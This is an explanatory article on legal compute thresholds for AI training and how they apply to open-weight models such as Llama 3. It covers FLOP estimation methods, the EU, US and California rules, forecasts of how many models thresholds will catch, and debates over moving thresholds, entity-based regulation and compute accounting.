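# Compute thresholds for AI training and whether they can bind after a model is released

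## Training compute, open weights and why timing matters

A compute threshold is a legal limit on the computation used to train an AI model, above which the developer has extra obligations. The developer may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, obtain a licence or, in the strictest version, stop. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The measure appeals to regulators because it is a plain number and developers can calculate it before training begins.

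Applying a compute threshold is more complicated when a developer lets anyone download the finished model, as Meta did in 2024 with its Llama 3 language models. The threshold measures the computation used in training, and what the threshold can still achieve after release depends on what training produces.

### What a training run leaves behind

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and a very large set of numbers used in those operations, called parameters or weights. Training sets the weights. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens (pieces of words, averaging just under four characters each for English text in Llama 3), has the model repeatedly predict the next token, and after each batch adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved its predictions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account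 of the process, divides training into two stages. Pre-training on trillions of tokens gives the model its command of language and most of its knowledge. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and use tools, and Meta also added safety measures at this stage.

Training produces a file of weights. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion of them, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone who has the file can run the model, which is called inference, using ordinary software and without the developer's help or knowledge. Users of a closed model never get the file. They type into a web page or send requests to the company's servers, and the company can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or shut off the service.

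NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, wrote in a July 2024 report on open models that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer see what users do with the model, moderate its use or take access away. Users can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on their own data, at far lower cost than building one from scratch. They can use the same technique to remove its safeguards.

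Inference does take hardware, and the largest model needs a lot of it. Meta acknowledges in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) that the average developer will find the 405-billion-weight version hard to use. Meta stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the file size and lets the model run on a single server. The servers Meta used for training each have eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, or 640 gigabytes in total, which is enough for the 8-bit version but not the 16-bit one. The smaller models need much less hardware. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, expected the 8-billion-weight version to run comfortably on consumer machines, and he had already run a 70-billion-weight model on an Apple computer with 64 gigabytes of memory.

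### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. Chip makers, by contrast, quote speed in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

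For a language model there is a shortcut that needs only two facts about it:

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting the operations per weight for each token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, or 2N for the whole model. The backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, because the computer has to calculate both a correction for the weights and an error signal for the previous layer. The total is about 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

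In deriving the formula, Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation needed to compare each token with the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. With Llama 3's published dimensions, their fuller expression puts the omission at about 4 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter model and 13 per cent for the 8-billion one. Researchers also disagree about whether N should include the embedding table, the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces part of the conflict between those two sets of results to that choice. In the 405-billion model, the table holds about half a per cent of the weights. Errors of this size matter only for a model whose training compute is very close to a legal threshold.

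A more important convention is which parameters N counts. Llama 3 is a dense model, which uses every weight to process every token. Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the weights are active for any given token. For these models, N usually counts only the active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. A model can therefore have a very large file but require only modest training compute.

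The Llama 3 figures come out as follows.

| Model | First release | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18 April 2024 | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

In July Meta also released 3.1 versions of the two smaller models, which handle more languages and much longer inputs. The result for the 405B matches the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Meta's paper. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same totals for all three sizes, but its figure for the 405B is also based on parameter count and dataset size, so it is not a fully independent check.

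Training compute is easy to calculate when a developer discloses the parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D), but estimates are unreliable when it discloses neither. Epoch AI tested how well it could estimate compute without those numbers by setting aside the known figures for the Llama 3 family and inferring them from the models' benchmark scores. Its estimate for the 70B model was 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the known figure, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

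### Triggers and caps

A threshold can work as a trigger or as a cap. A trigger lets developers train above the threshold but requires them to take steps such as reporting, testing and securing the weights. A cap forbids training above the threshold.

Heim and Koessler argue for triggers, but their reasoning also applies to caps. Training compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with what the model can do, which in turn correlates with the harm it might cause. Because each of these correlations is loose, compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler would therefore use it only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for a closer look, and would base any next steps on tests of actual capability. They also argue that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. A cap is about as strict as a requirement can be, so on this view it would need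 either a very high threshold or some better evidence alongside the compute count.

A capability test can only be run on a model that has already been trained, and from then on the weights can leak or the developer can publish them. Someone who thinks that one bad release could do irreparable damage may therefore prefer a compute threshold, even though it is less precise, because it can apply before the model exists. Heim and Koessler partly support this view. They accept precautionary measures tied to compute as long as the developer can drop them if later tests show they are not needed.

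A cap can limit training only until the run ends. After that, the state can punish a developer who broke the cap, but the training has already happened. A trigger can still impose duties on a finished model, although some of these, such as testing before release, make sense only up to a certain date.

### One training run, many copies

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100 chips from a cluster of about 24,000, all in one data-centre building. Each chip performed around 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, the training run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 67 days without a pause. A regulator looking for runs of this size has few buildings to search and one company to question. Heim and Koessler point out that a computing provider can also confirm how much computing power a developer used without seeing the model.

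Using the 405B to produce one token requires only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ in total. The computation used to train the model would produce about 47 trillion tokens. A single user needs a tiny fraction of that and can get it from one server, rented or owned. By Meta's count, people had downloaded Llama models more than 300 million times before the 405B came out. More than 25 companies offered services for the new models on the first day.

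A rule about training applies to one event in one place, while a rule about a published model has to deal with copies whose number and location nobody knows. NTIA thinks takedown requests could have some effect, because large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, but small models do not need those data centres. A developer can also release a model in a way that no central host can withdraw, as the French company Mistral AI did when it released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that passes pieces of a file directly between users.

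### Three meanings of "too late"

People often say that it is too late to regulate a model once its weights are public. They may mean that the law can no longer apply to the model, that nobody can get the weights back, or that the capability will remain available permanently. One of these can be true of a model even if another is not.

Legislators largely decide whether the law can apply to a model after its release. Meta can still file documents, report incidents and pay fines, and so can the companies that host copies. An order to test a model before publication is pointless once the model is out, but an order to disclose the training compute works just as well three years later. Legislators may still choose to exempt older models, out of fairness to developers who followed the rules of their time or because regulating old models seems not worth the trouble.

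The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release of a model's weights as irreversible, since anyone can go on downloading, changing and sharing them. Meta could withdraw the 405B by taking down its own copy and asking hosts to do the same, which would make the model somewhat harder for new users to obtain. A recall would have to reach the copies people already have. Carmakers can attempt a recall because each car is a single object, usually with a registered owner, but weights can be duplicated perfectly and no register shows who holds them. Developers who have tried withdrawal have found copies still in circulation.

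Even if a recall somehow removed every copy of the 405B, probably no one would now lose the ability to do what it does. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, which ranks models on a composite of benchmark results, had it third of 67 models at release and 162nd of 240 by mid-2026. But the ranking includes closed models, which their owners can still switch off, and a composite score does not show that any given higher-ranked model matches the 405B at a particular dangerous task.

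A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), relying on a 2025 estimate, put the lag at several months. Capability can also pass from one model to another without anyone copying weights. When Meta released the 405B in July, it changed its licence to let developers use the model's outputs to improve other models. It also promoted the model for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

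Whether a restriction comes too late depends on what it is meant to do. The law can apply for as long as there is someone to hold responsible. Containing the weights becomes practically impossible after the first downloads. Keeping the capability from the public depends on what others have released: if comparable models are already free to download, it is too late before the new model comes out, but if none exist, withholding the weights may delay public access. NTIA's approach to restrictions follows from this. It considers how much risk a future open model would add to the risk from closed models, other technologies and already published weights, and it expects any limit on availability to work best on models not yet widely released.

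NTIA acknowledges that researchers do most of their work on models that are already out, so proof that a model is dangerous enough to withhold may come only after its release. Compute can be estimated earlier. When Meta (2024) announced the 8B and 70B models that April, it reported a training set of over 15 trillion tokens and said a larger model, with over 400 billion parameters, was still in training. Assuming the larger model used the same amount of text, anyone could have multiplied the parameter count by the token count and by six to get 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That estimate was within about 5 per cent of the final figure and could have been made three months before the 405B's weights were public.

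## Choosing the threshold and seeing which models it catches

The training compute of Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, falls between the European and American thresholds. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, applies its strictest duties for AI models above 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. European law presumes that a model trained with as much compute as Llama 3 405B poses a systemic risk, but the American order's reporting duties did not apply to it.

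Some proposals set much lower thresholds. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Countries that signed it would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | What applies above it | Status | Llama 3 models above it |
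|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest; testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | 405B |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Basic duties on documentation and copyright | In use, not legally binding | All three |
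| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Notify the government, report on security of the weights, share test results | Revoked January 2025 | None |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, duty of reasonable care | Vetoed September 2024 | None |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework, reports on new models and on incidents | In force since January 2026 | None |
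| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | None |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP (cap), monitoring from 10²² | Prohibition | Proposal | 70B and 405B forbidden, 8B monitored |

The last column shows that each tenfold change in the threshold adds or drops a whole size class of Llama 3 models. A threshold of 10²⁶ covers none of them, 10²⁵ covers the 405B, 10²⁴ also covers the 70B, and 10²³ covers the 8B as well.

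### A number that shifts the burden of proof

The EU's threshold creates only a presumption. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that has them counts as posing systemic risk.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can dispute the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model is not among the most capable or, for some other reason, does not pose systemic risks. The extra duties stop once the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific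 panel, designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

The threshold mostly decides who has the burden of proof. The developer must show that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is not among the most advanced, while the Commission must show that a model below it is. The developer's case gets easier every year as a model ages, because the model is compared with the best ones available. Meta would have struggled to make that case for its 405B model in July 2024, when it was near the top of Epoch AI's ranking. By mid-2026 the model had fallen far enough that Meta could make the case quite easily, though the Commission might still worry about how widely it is used.

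Crossing the 10²⁵ threshold adds more duties for a developer that publishes open weights than for a closed one. The Act exempts developers of models under a genuinely free and open-source licence from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose all these exemptions once the model counts as posing systemic risk, so they take on the duties they had been exempt from as well as the new ones that closed developers also face.

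The lower European figure, 10²³, helps to identify which models are general-purpose. The Commission chose it because it is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The Commission treats the figure as only an indication, so a model above it may be too narrow for the rules to apply, and the rules may still cover one below it that can do a wide range of tasks.

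For the first year after these duties began, the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The open models near the line

Epoch AI searched the big laboratories' releases, the top of the benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models, and by mid-2025 had found 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. At least four of them have weights that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10²⁵) and xAI's Grok 2 (3.0 × 10²⁵). The Mistral figure is the least certain, since Epoch inferred it from cluster details and benchmark scores. Epoch could not tell whether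 another 22 models were above the threshold.

All four models fall in a narrow band above the European threshold and below the American one. A regulator using a threshold of 10²⁶ would so far have had almost no open models to regulate. Meta was developing a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch provisionally estimated at 5.2 × 10²⁵, but it would also have been below 10²⁶.

The strong open-weight models of early 2026 came from Chinese developers, and their training compute is lower still. GLM-5, which Zhipu AI released in February, has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token. With 28.5 trillion training tokens, that gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5, released in January, by training an earlier model on about 15 trillion more tokens. It uses 32 billion parameters per token, and the two rounds of training total about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These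 figures leave out post-training, which may be substantial. By this count, both models used about as much compute as the two-year-old Llama 3 70B and fall below the threshold for the EU's presumption, although they are far more capable than Llama 3 70B.

If any open-weight model has passed 10²⁶ FLOP, it is most likely Grok 3. Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on training time, the available hardware and statements from xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. When xAI published the Grok 2 weights in August 2025, Musk said Grok 3's would follow in about six months. If xAI has released them, a model trained with more than four times the compute of the American threshold is free to download. Otherwise, the largest open model in this group is still the 405B, which would have needed 2.6 times as much training compute to reach 10²⁶.

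### Why use a crude number at all

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thinks the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed number. In one of her examples, the smallest Llama 3 model, the 8B, outperforms Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 that took about five times as much compute to train. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would catch Falcon but miss the better model.

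Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms erode a fixed threshold, but they think the erosion is gradual enough for a regulator to keep up. They also doubt that a developer can exploit it, because with the algorithms available at any given time, cutting compute to stay under the threshold generally produces a weaker and so less risky model. Efficiency gains come from research that everyone is doing anyway.

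*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, offers another reply. It considers dangers that no current model poses but a future one might, such as giving an amateur real help in building a biological weapon. Such abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A regulator could therefore set the threshold above the current generation, test every model that crosses it, and raise it again if the tests find nothing dangerous. For this purpose, it does not matter that next year's small models will match this year's large ones, because someone will already have tested the large ones.

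That answer works well for the first appearance of a dangerous ability but less well for its spread, which the essay explicitly sets aside. If testers find that a closed model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help with an attack, the developer can add safeguards or restrict access. But a year or two later, someone may publish the weights of a model that has the same ability and was trained with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and a threshold that has risen in the meantime will not catch it. Hooker's objection is strongest in this case, and the EU's power to designate a model regardless of its compute is most useful.

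Hooker also objects that training compute leaves out much of what now makes a system capable. Developers can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer during use, or by training it on text that another model wrote. By 2025 this objection had become more accepted among people on the other side of the debate. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, concede in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a set of outside studies for the European Commission's research centre, that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened for reasons of this kind. They still call compute the best measure available before a model is deployed, which is a narrower claim than saying it tracks capability well.

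A regulator could also use the number of users, which Heim and Koessler consider somewhat useful alongside compute. But nobody can count users before release, so this measure comes too late for a first filter, and with open weights nobody can count them reliably afterwards either. Capability tests also come later, and Transformer argues that testing every new model would ruin small companies to produce thousands of evaluations with foreseeable results. Hooker would prefer an index that combines several measures of risk, together with thresholds that change as the field does. An index would probably catch more of the right models, but it would be harder for a developer to calculate before training.

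Heim and Koessler also argue on practical grounds that, because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out the small developers who could least afford compliance. But compute thresholds bother people who want the law to stay neutral between technologies. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, sees the EU's reliance on "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" as a significant break with the Act's original approach, which judged AI systems by the context of their use.

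Much of this dispute depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler object that Hooker misdescribes the existing rules, and they have a point. Executive Order 14110 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government of planned training, describe how they protected the weights and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but it didn't ban anything. A crude threshold is good enough when wrongly catching a model means only some paperwork and a few weeks of testing for the developer.

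Under a cap such as MIRI's, each false alarm bans a useful model. The cap would have stopped Llama 3 70B, which by most accounts did little harm. MIRI argues that a single failure with superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and that preventing it justifies losing any number of useful models. Anyone who thinks such a failure is unlikely will find the cap far too strict, and better data on compute would not settle the disagreement.

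Missing a dangerous model is a worse error when its weights are open, because the regulator can do little about the copies already out. This is a reason to start testing at a lower threshold for models whose developers intend to publish the weights. None of the laws in the table does this, and the EU instead exempts open-source models from some of its rules until they reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How many models a fixed threshold will catch

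A regulator also needs enough staff to oversee the models above its threshold, and if the threshold is fixed, their number grows quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this growth in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. By the end of 2028 they expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (median 81), where both ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

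Their method estimates how many models the world's AI computing power can train. They first project how much computing power will be available. Epoch AI's data on notable models showed total training compute growing 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate analysis of chip production, chip efficiency and data-centre spending suggested 3.4-fold growth for AI computing as a whole. Kumar and Manning gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold growth a year.

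Next they exclude the computing power used for running models and for experiments. They assume that 40 per cent of the total goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

Then they divide the training budget by model size. They found that models ten times larger have consistently received, as a group, about ten times as much compute. In 2023 the total was 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10²⁵ of it. Models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra accounted for 90 per cent of the total, and the next size class down accounted for 8.6 per cent. For future years, the simulation draws models at random in each size class until it has used up that class's share, then counts how many are above each threshold.

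The result depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is. At most two developers can each carry out a run that takes half of all training compute, while up to twenty can if each run takes a twentieth. Kumar and Manning let the largest run's share of compute vary between 5 and 50 per cent. For the years from 2025, they gave more weight to the lower values because they expect newcomers to keep joining.

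The forecast may be too low because Epoch's database includes only models that are notable in some way, such as being expensive, widely used or highly cited. It could instead overstate how many models European rules would cover, because many will never reach the European market and video generators may not count as general-purpose. The forecast also doesn't estimate how many of the models will have open weights. But the upward trend does not depend on these details, since even at the low end of the range, the number of models above 10²⁵ more than triples in under four years.

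Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, would shrink the regulator's list for only two or three years before the same problem returned. The median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, well over twice as many as were above 10²⁵ when Kumar and Manning wrote.

### Letting the threshold move

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold tied to the largest training run so far, which catches every model within a factor of ten of it. The count then stays stable, with a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 and a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. (The 165 models above 10²⁵ are a running total, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Four years at 15 a year would make about 60.)

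Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A list of that length suits an office with limited staff. The paper suggests setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known runs, or having it follow the general trend so that a single huge run cannot shift it. In the meantime, Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and have the regulator review it twice a year. They consider 10²⁵ too low because it includes earlier generations of models that probably pose no systemic risk.

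The clear advantage of a fixed threshold is that a developer knows whether it covers its model. Under a relative threshold, the law that applies to a company's next model depends on what a competitor did last month, which the competitor may not have disclosed. When Epoch has to infer training compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator that receives confidential notifications would have better information than the companies it regulates.

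A more serious problem for open weights is that a model can fall below a moving threshold even though its weights haven't changed, as the Llama 3 family shows. When Meta released the 70B in April 2024, the largest run on Epoch's list was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁴, would have covered the 70B, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, and the 405B released that July. In February 2025 xAI launched Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, which would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10²⁵ and left both Llama models below it. The 405B would have counted as a frontier model for about seven months, but people who had downloaded it could still do everything with it that they could on the first day.

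A legislator can avoid this by fixing a model's status permanently at release. That suits continuing duties, such as reporting incidents, but the list of covered models then grows every year, though more slowly than under a fixed threshold. Erben and colleagues say the choice depends on the regulator's purpose. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the regulator wants early warning of what is coming, but it has to fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to cover every model that has reached a certain level of ability. One threshold cannot serve both purposes, and a regulator worried mainly about open weights has more reason than others to want the falling one.

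Other considerations can raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler would raise it if the models above it proved harmless, or if cheaper computing put so many small developers above it that the burden of oversight was out of proportion to the risk. They also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well institutions can absorb an attack. A model that was alarming at release may need less attention later if society adapts to its abilities, for instance because defenders have the same tools.

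### Has the EU moved its threshold?

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

Pressure to use that power grew in 2025. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers and known for warning about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

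The Commission then moved slowly. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), a February summary of an internal note, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the 2023 figure as already outdated and reports that tens of models are expected to pass it within months.

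No change to the threshold has been publicly reported, so it was apparently still 10²⁵ when the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and added prohibitions and enforcement powers, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A new compute threshold would more likely come separately, as a delegated act.

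Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would matter more for open models than for closed ones. The companies with the largest closed models are already training at that scale or will be soon, so they would stay on the list. All four of the open models that Epoch put above 10²⁵, including Mistral's, would drop off the list, and their developers could claim the open-source exemptions again if their licences qualified. The Commission could still designate one of these models, but it would have to justify the designation itself.

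### Regulating the company instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes changing what the threshold measures instead of debating where to set it. Its rules would apply to large AI developers as companies. A company's annual spending on AI research and development or on computing, for example, could trigger them. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change too fast for a regulator to write a separate rule for each.

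Their main objection to thresholds for models is that a model is the wrong unit. A modern AI system may combine several models with other software, and part of its ability comes from the computing power it uses while running. The training compute of any one model doesn't account for this. They also expect a figure written into law to go out of date, and they doubt that an agency allowed to update it would find that easy. California's SB 1047 drew this criticism in 2024 because its 10²⁶ threshold would have covered more and more ordinary models as computing got cheaper. Its sponsors responded by adding the $100 million cost test.

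Some of the dangers that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan don't involve a particular model. A thief might steal a laboratory's algorithmic secrets, or an employee might sabotage its internal safety systems. A rule that applies to companies rather than models can cover these dangers directly. The regulator would also have few companies to oversee, since they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

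A spending test would have covered Meta in 2024 regardless of the size of its models, and could have imposed duties on it for the 8B version of Llama 3 as well as the 405B. This is an advantage over a compute threshold, because most people can run only the smaller models. A spending test would do less about a developer that spends little and releases a powerful model. Such a developer can release weights as easily as Meta can, and may well be in another country.

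SB 53 combines the two approaches. It applies only to companies that train a model above 10²⁶, and its heavier duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. Meta's revenue is many times that amount, but no model in the Llama 3 family would have brought it under the law. A start-up that trained a model above 10²⁶ and gave the weights away would be a frontier developer under the statute, but it would have only the lighter duties as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million.

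## Counting compute and acting before the weights are published

An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models gives two ways to estimate a model's training compute and so determine whether it crosses a legal threshold. An architecture-based estimate starts from the model and, for a dense language model, simplifies to 6ND. A hardware-based estimate starts from the chips. Developers must record how they made the estimate, which must be accurate to within 30 per cent, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a summary for lawyers.

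### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. In large runs it is usually well under half, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model, which is 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Meta reported utilisation of about 41 per cent with 16,384 chips running. Multiplying chip-seconds, rated speed and utilisation gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 per cent more than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculated from the parameter and token counts.

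Meta's utilisation figure describes the run when it was going well, which probably explains much of the gap. Meta logged 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch, most of them from hardware faults, and chip-hours accumulate even while chips are restarting. The two methods would agree if utilisation averaged 35 per cent over all the hours listed on the model card. A hardware count can also exceed 6ND because some developers save memory by having the chips repeat the forward pass instead of storing its results. This recomputation can raise the work per token from 6N operations to 8N.

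Utilisation is the easiest of the four numbers to get wrong or distort. At peak speed, Meta's chip-hours would come to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the American threshold. A regulator that knows only how many chips ran and for how long can therefore calculate the run's maximum compute but not its actual compute. A developer that reported 30 per cent utilisation instead of 41 would cut its reported total by more than a quarter.

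The 30 per cent margin makes no difference to the Llama 3 models. The 70B, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would still be below the EU's threshold if the true figure were 30 per cent higher. But a developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

A regulator can check one method against the other because they use different records. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can count the parameters, but the file doesn't include the number of training tokens, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's figure. Chip-hours are in the data-centre operator's logs. If the developer rented the chips, the operator is a separate company that can confirm the hours, but Meta trained the 405B in its own building and would have been confirming its own figures.

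### What belongs in the total

The EU's AI Act counts cumulative compute. Under its preamble, this covers compute used for any activity meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The total can be much larger than 6ND for the main training run.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. If a developer has the 405B generate a trillion tokens and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them, training the small model takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Generating the text takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP in total, 17 times as much. The small model is below the 10²³ figure that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models if only its training compute counts, but well above it if the compute for generating the text counts too.

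Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Each token takes about 2N operations to generate and another 6N to train on, and a count based on pre-training tokens leaves all of this out. GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2026, used about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training. Bringing its total to 10²⁵ through reinforcement learning alone would have required generating and training on about 10 trillion tokens. That is a lot, but a developer whose pre-training had stopped at 9.5 × 10²⁴ would need less than a sixth as many.

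People also disagree about whether to count failed and abandoned runs. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best, or restart from an earlier point when something goes wrong. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large AI companies set up, recommended that developers leave discarded branches and repeated calculations out of the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) objects that this would let developers move much of their work into exempt categories. Training ten versions and keeping the best improves the final model, even though the other nine contribute nothing to its weights.

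Casper and colleagues propose that developers count everything they spend on developing a model, including on any teacher model they train to produce its data. Their cautionary example is DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of the more powerful DeepSeek model from which V3 had learned.

The paper would exempt open resources that a developer gets free from someone else. Nobody may know how much compute went into a model found on the web, and the model gives the developer no added advantage because everyone can already use it. Oddly, the exemption means that two developers can report different amounts of compute for identical models. A stranger who downloaded the 405B and used it to make the small model described above would count less than 10²⁴ FLOP. If Meta made the same model, it would have to add the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP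 it spent on training the 405B, which would put it over the EU's threshold. The paper suggests that a developer should still count its own open releases from the previous six months or so, because otherwise it could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero.

Developers could also leave out of the count any work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national-security dangers or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues don't want a safety test to push a model over a threshold. But much safety work also makes a model more useful, and companies have a motive to label ordinary improvements as safety. Developers would therefore have to justify each exemption in a form an auditor can check.

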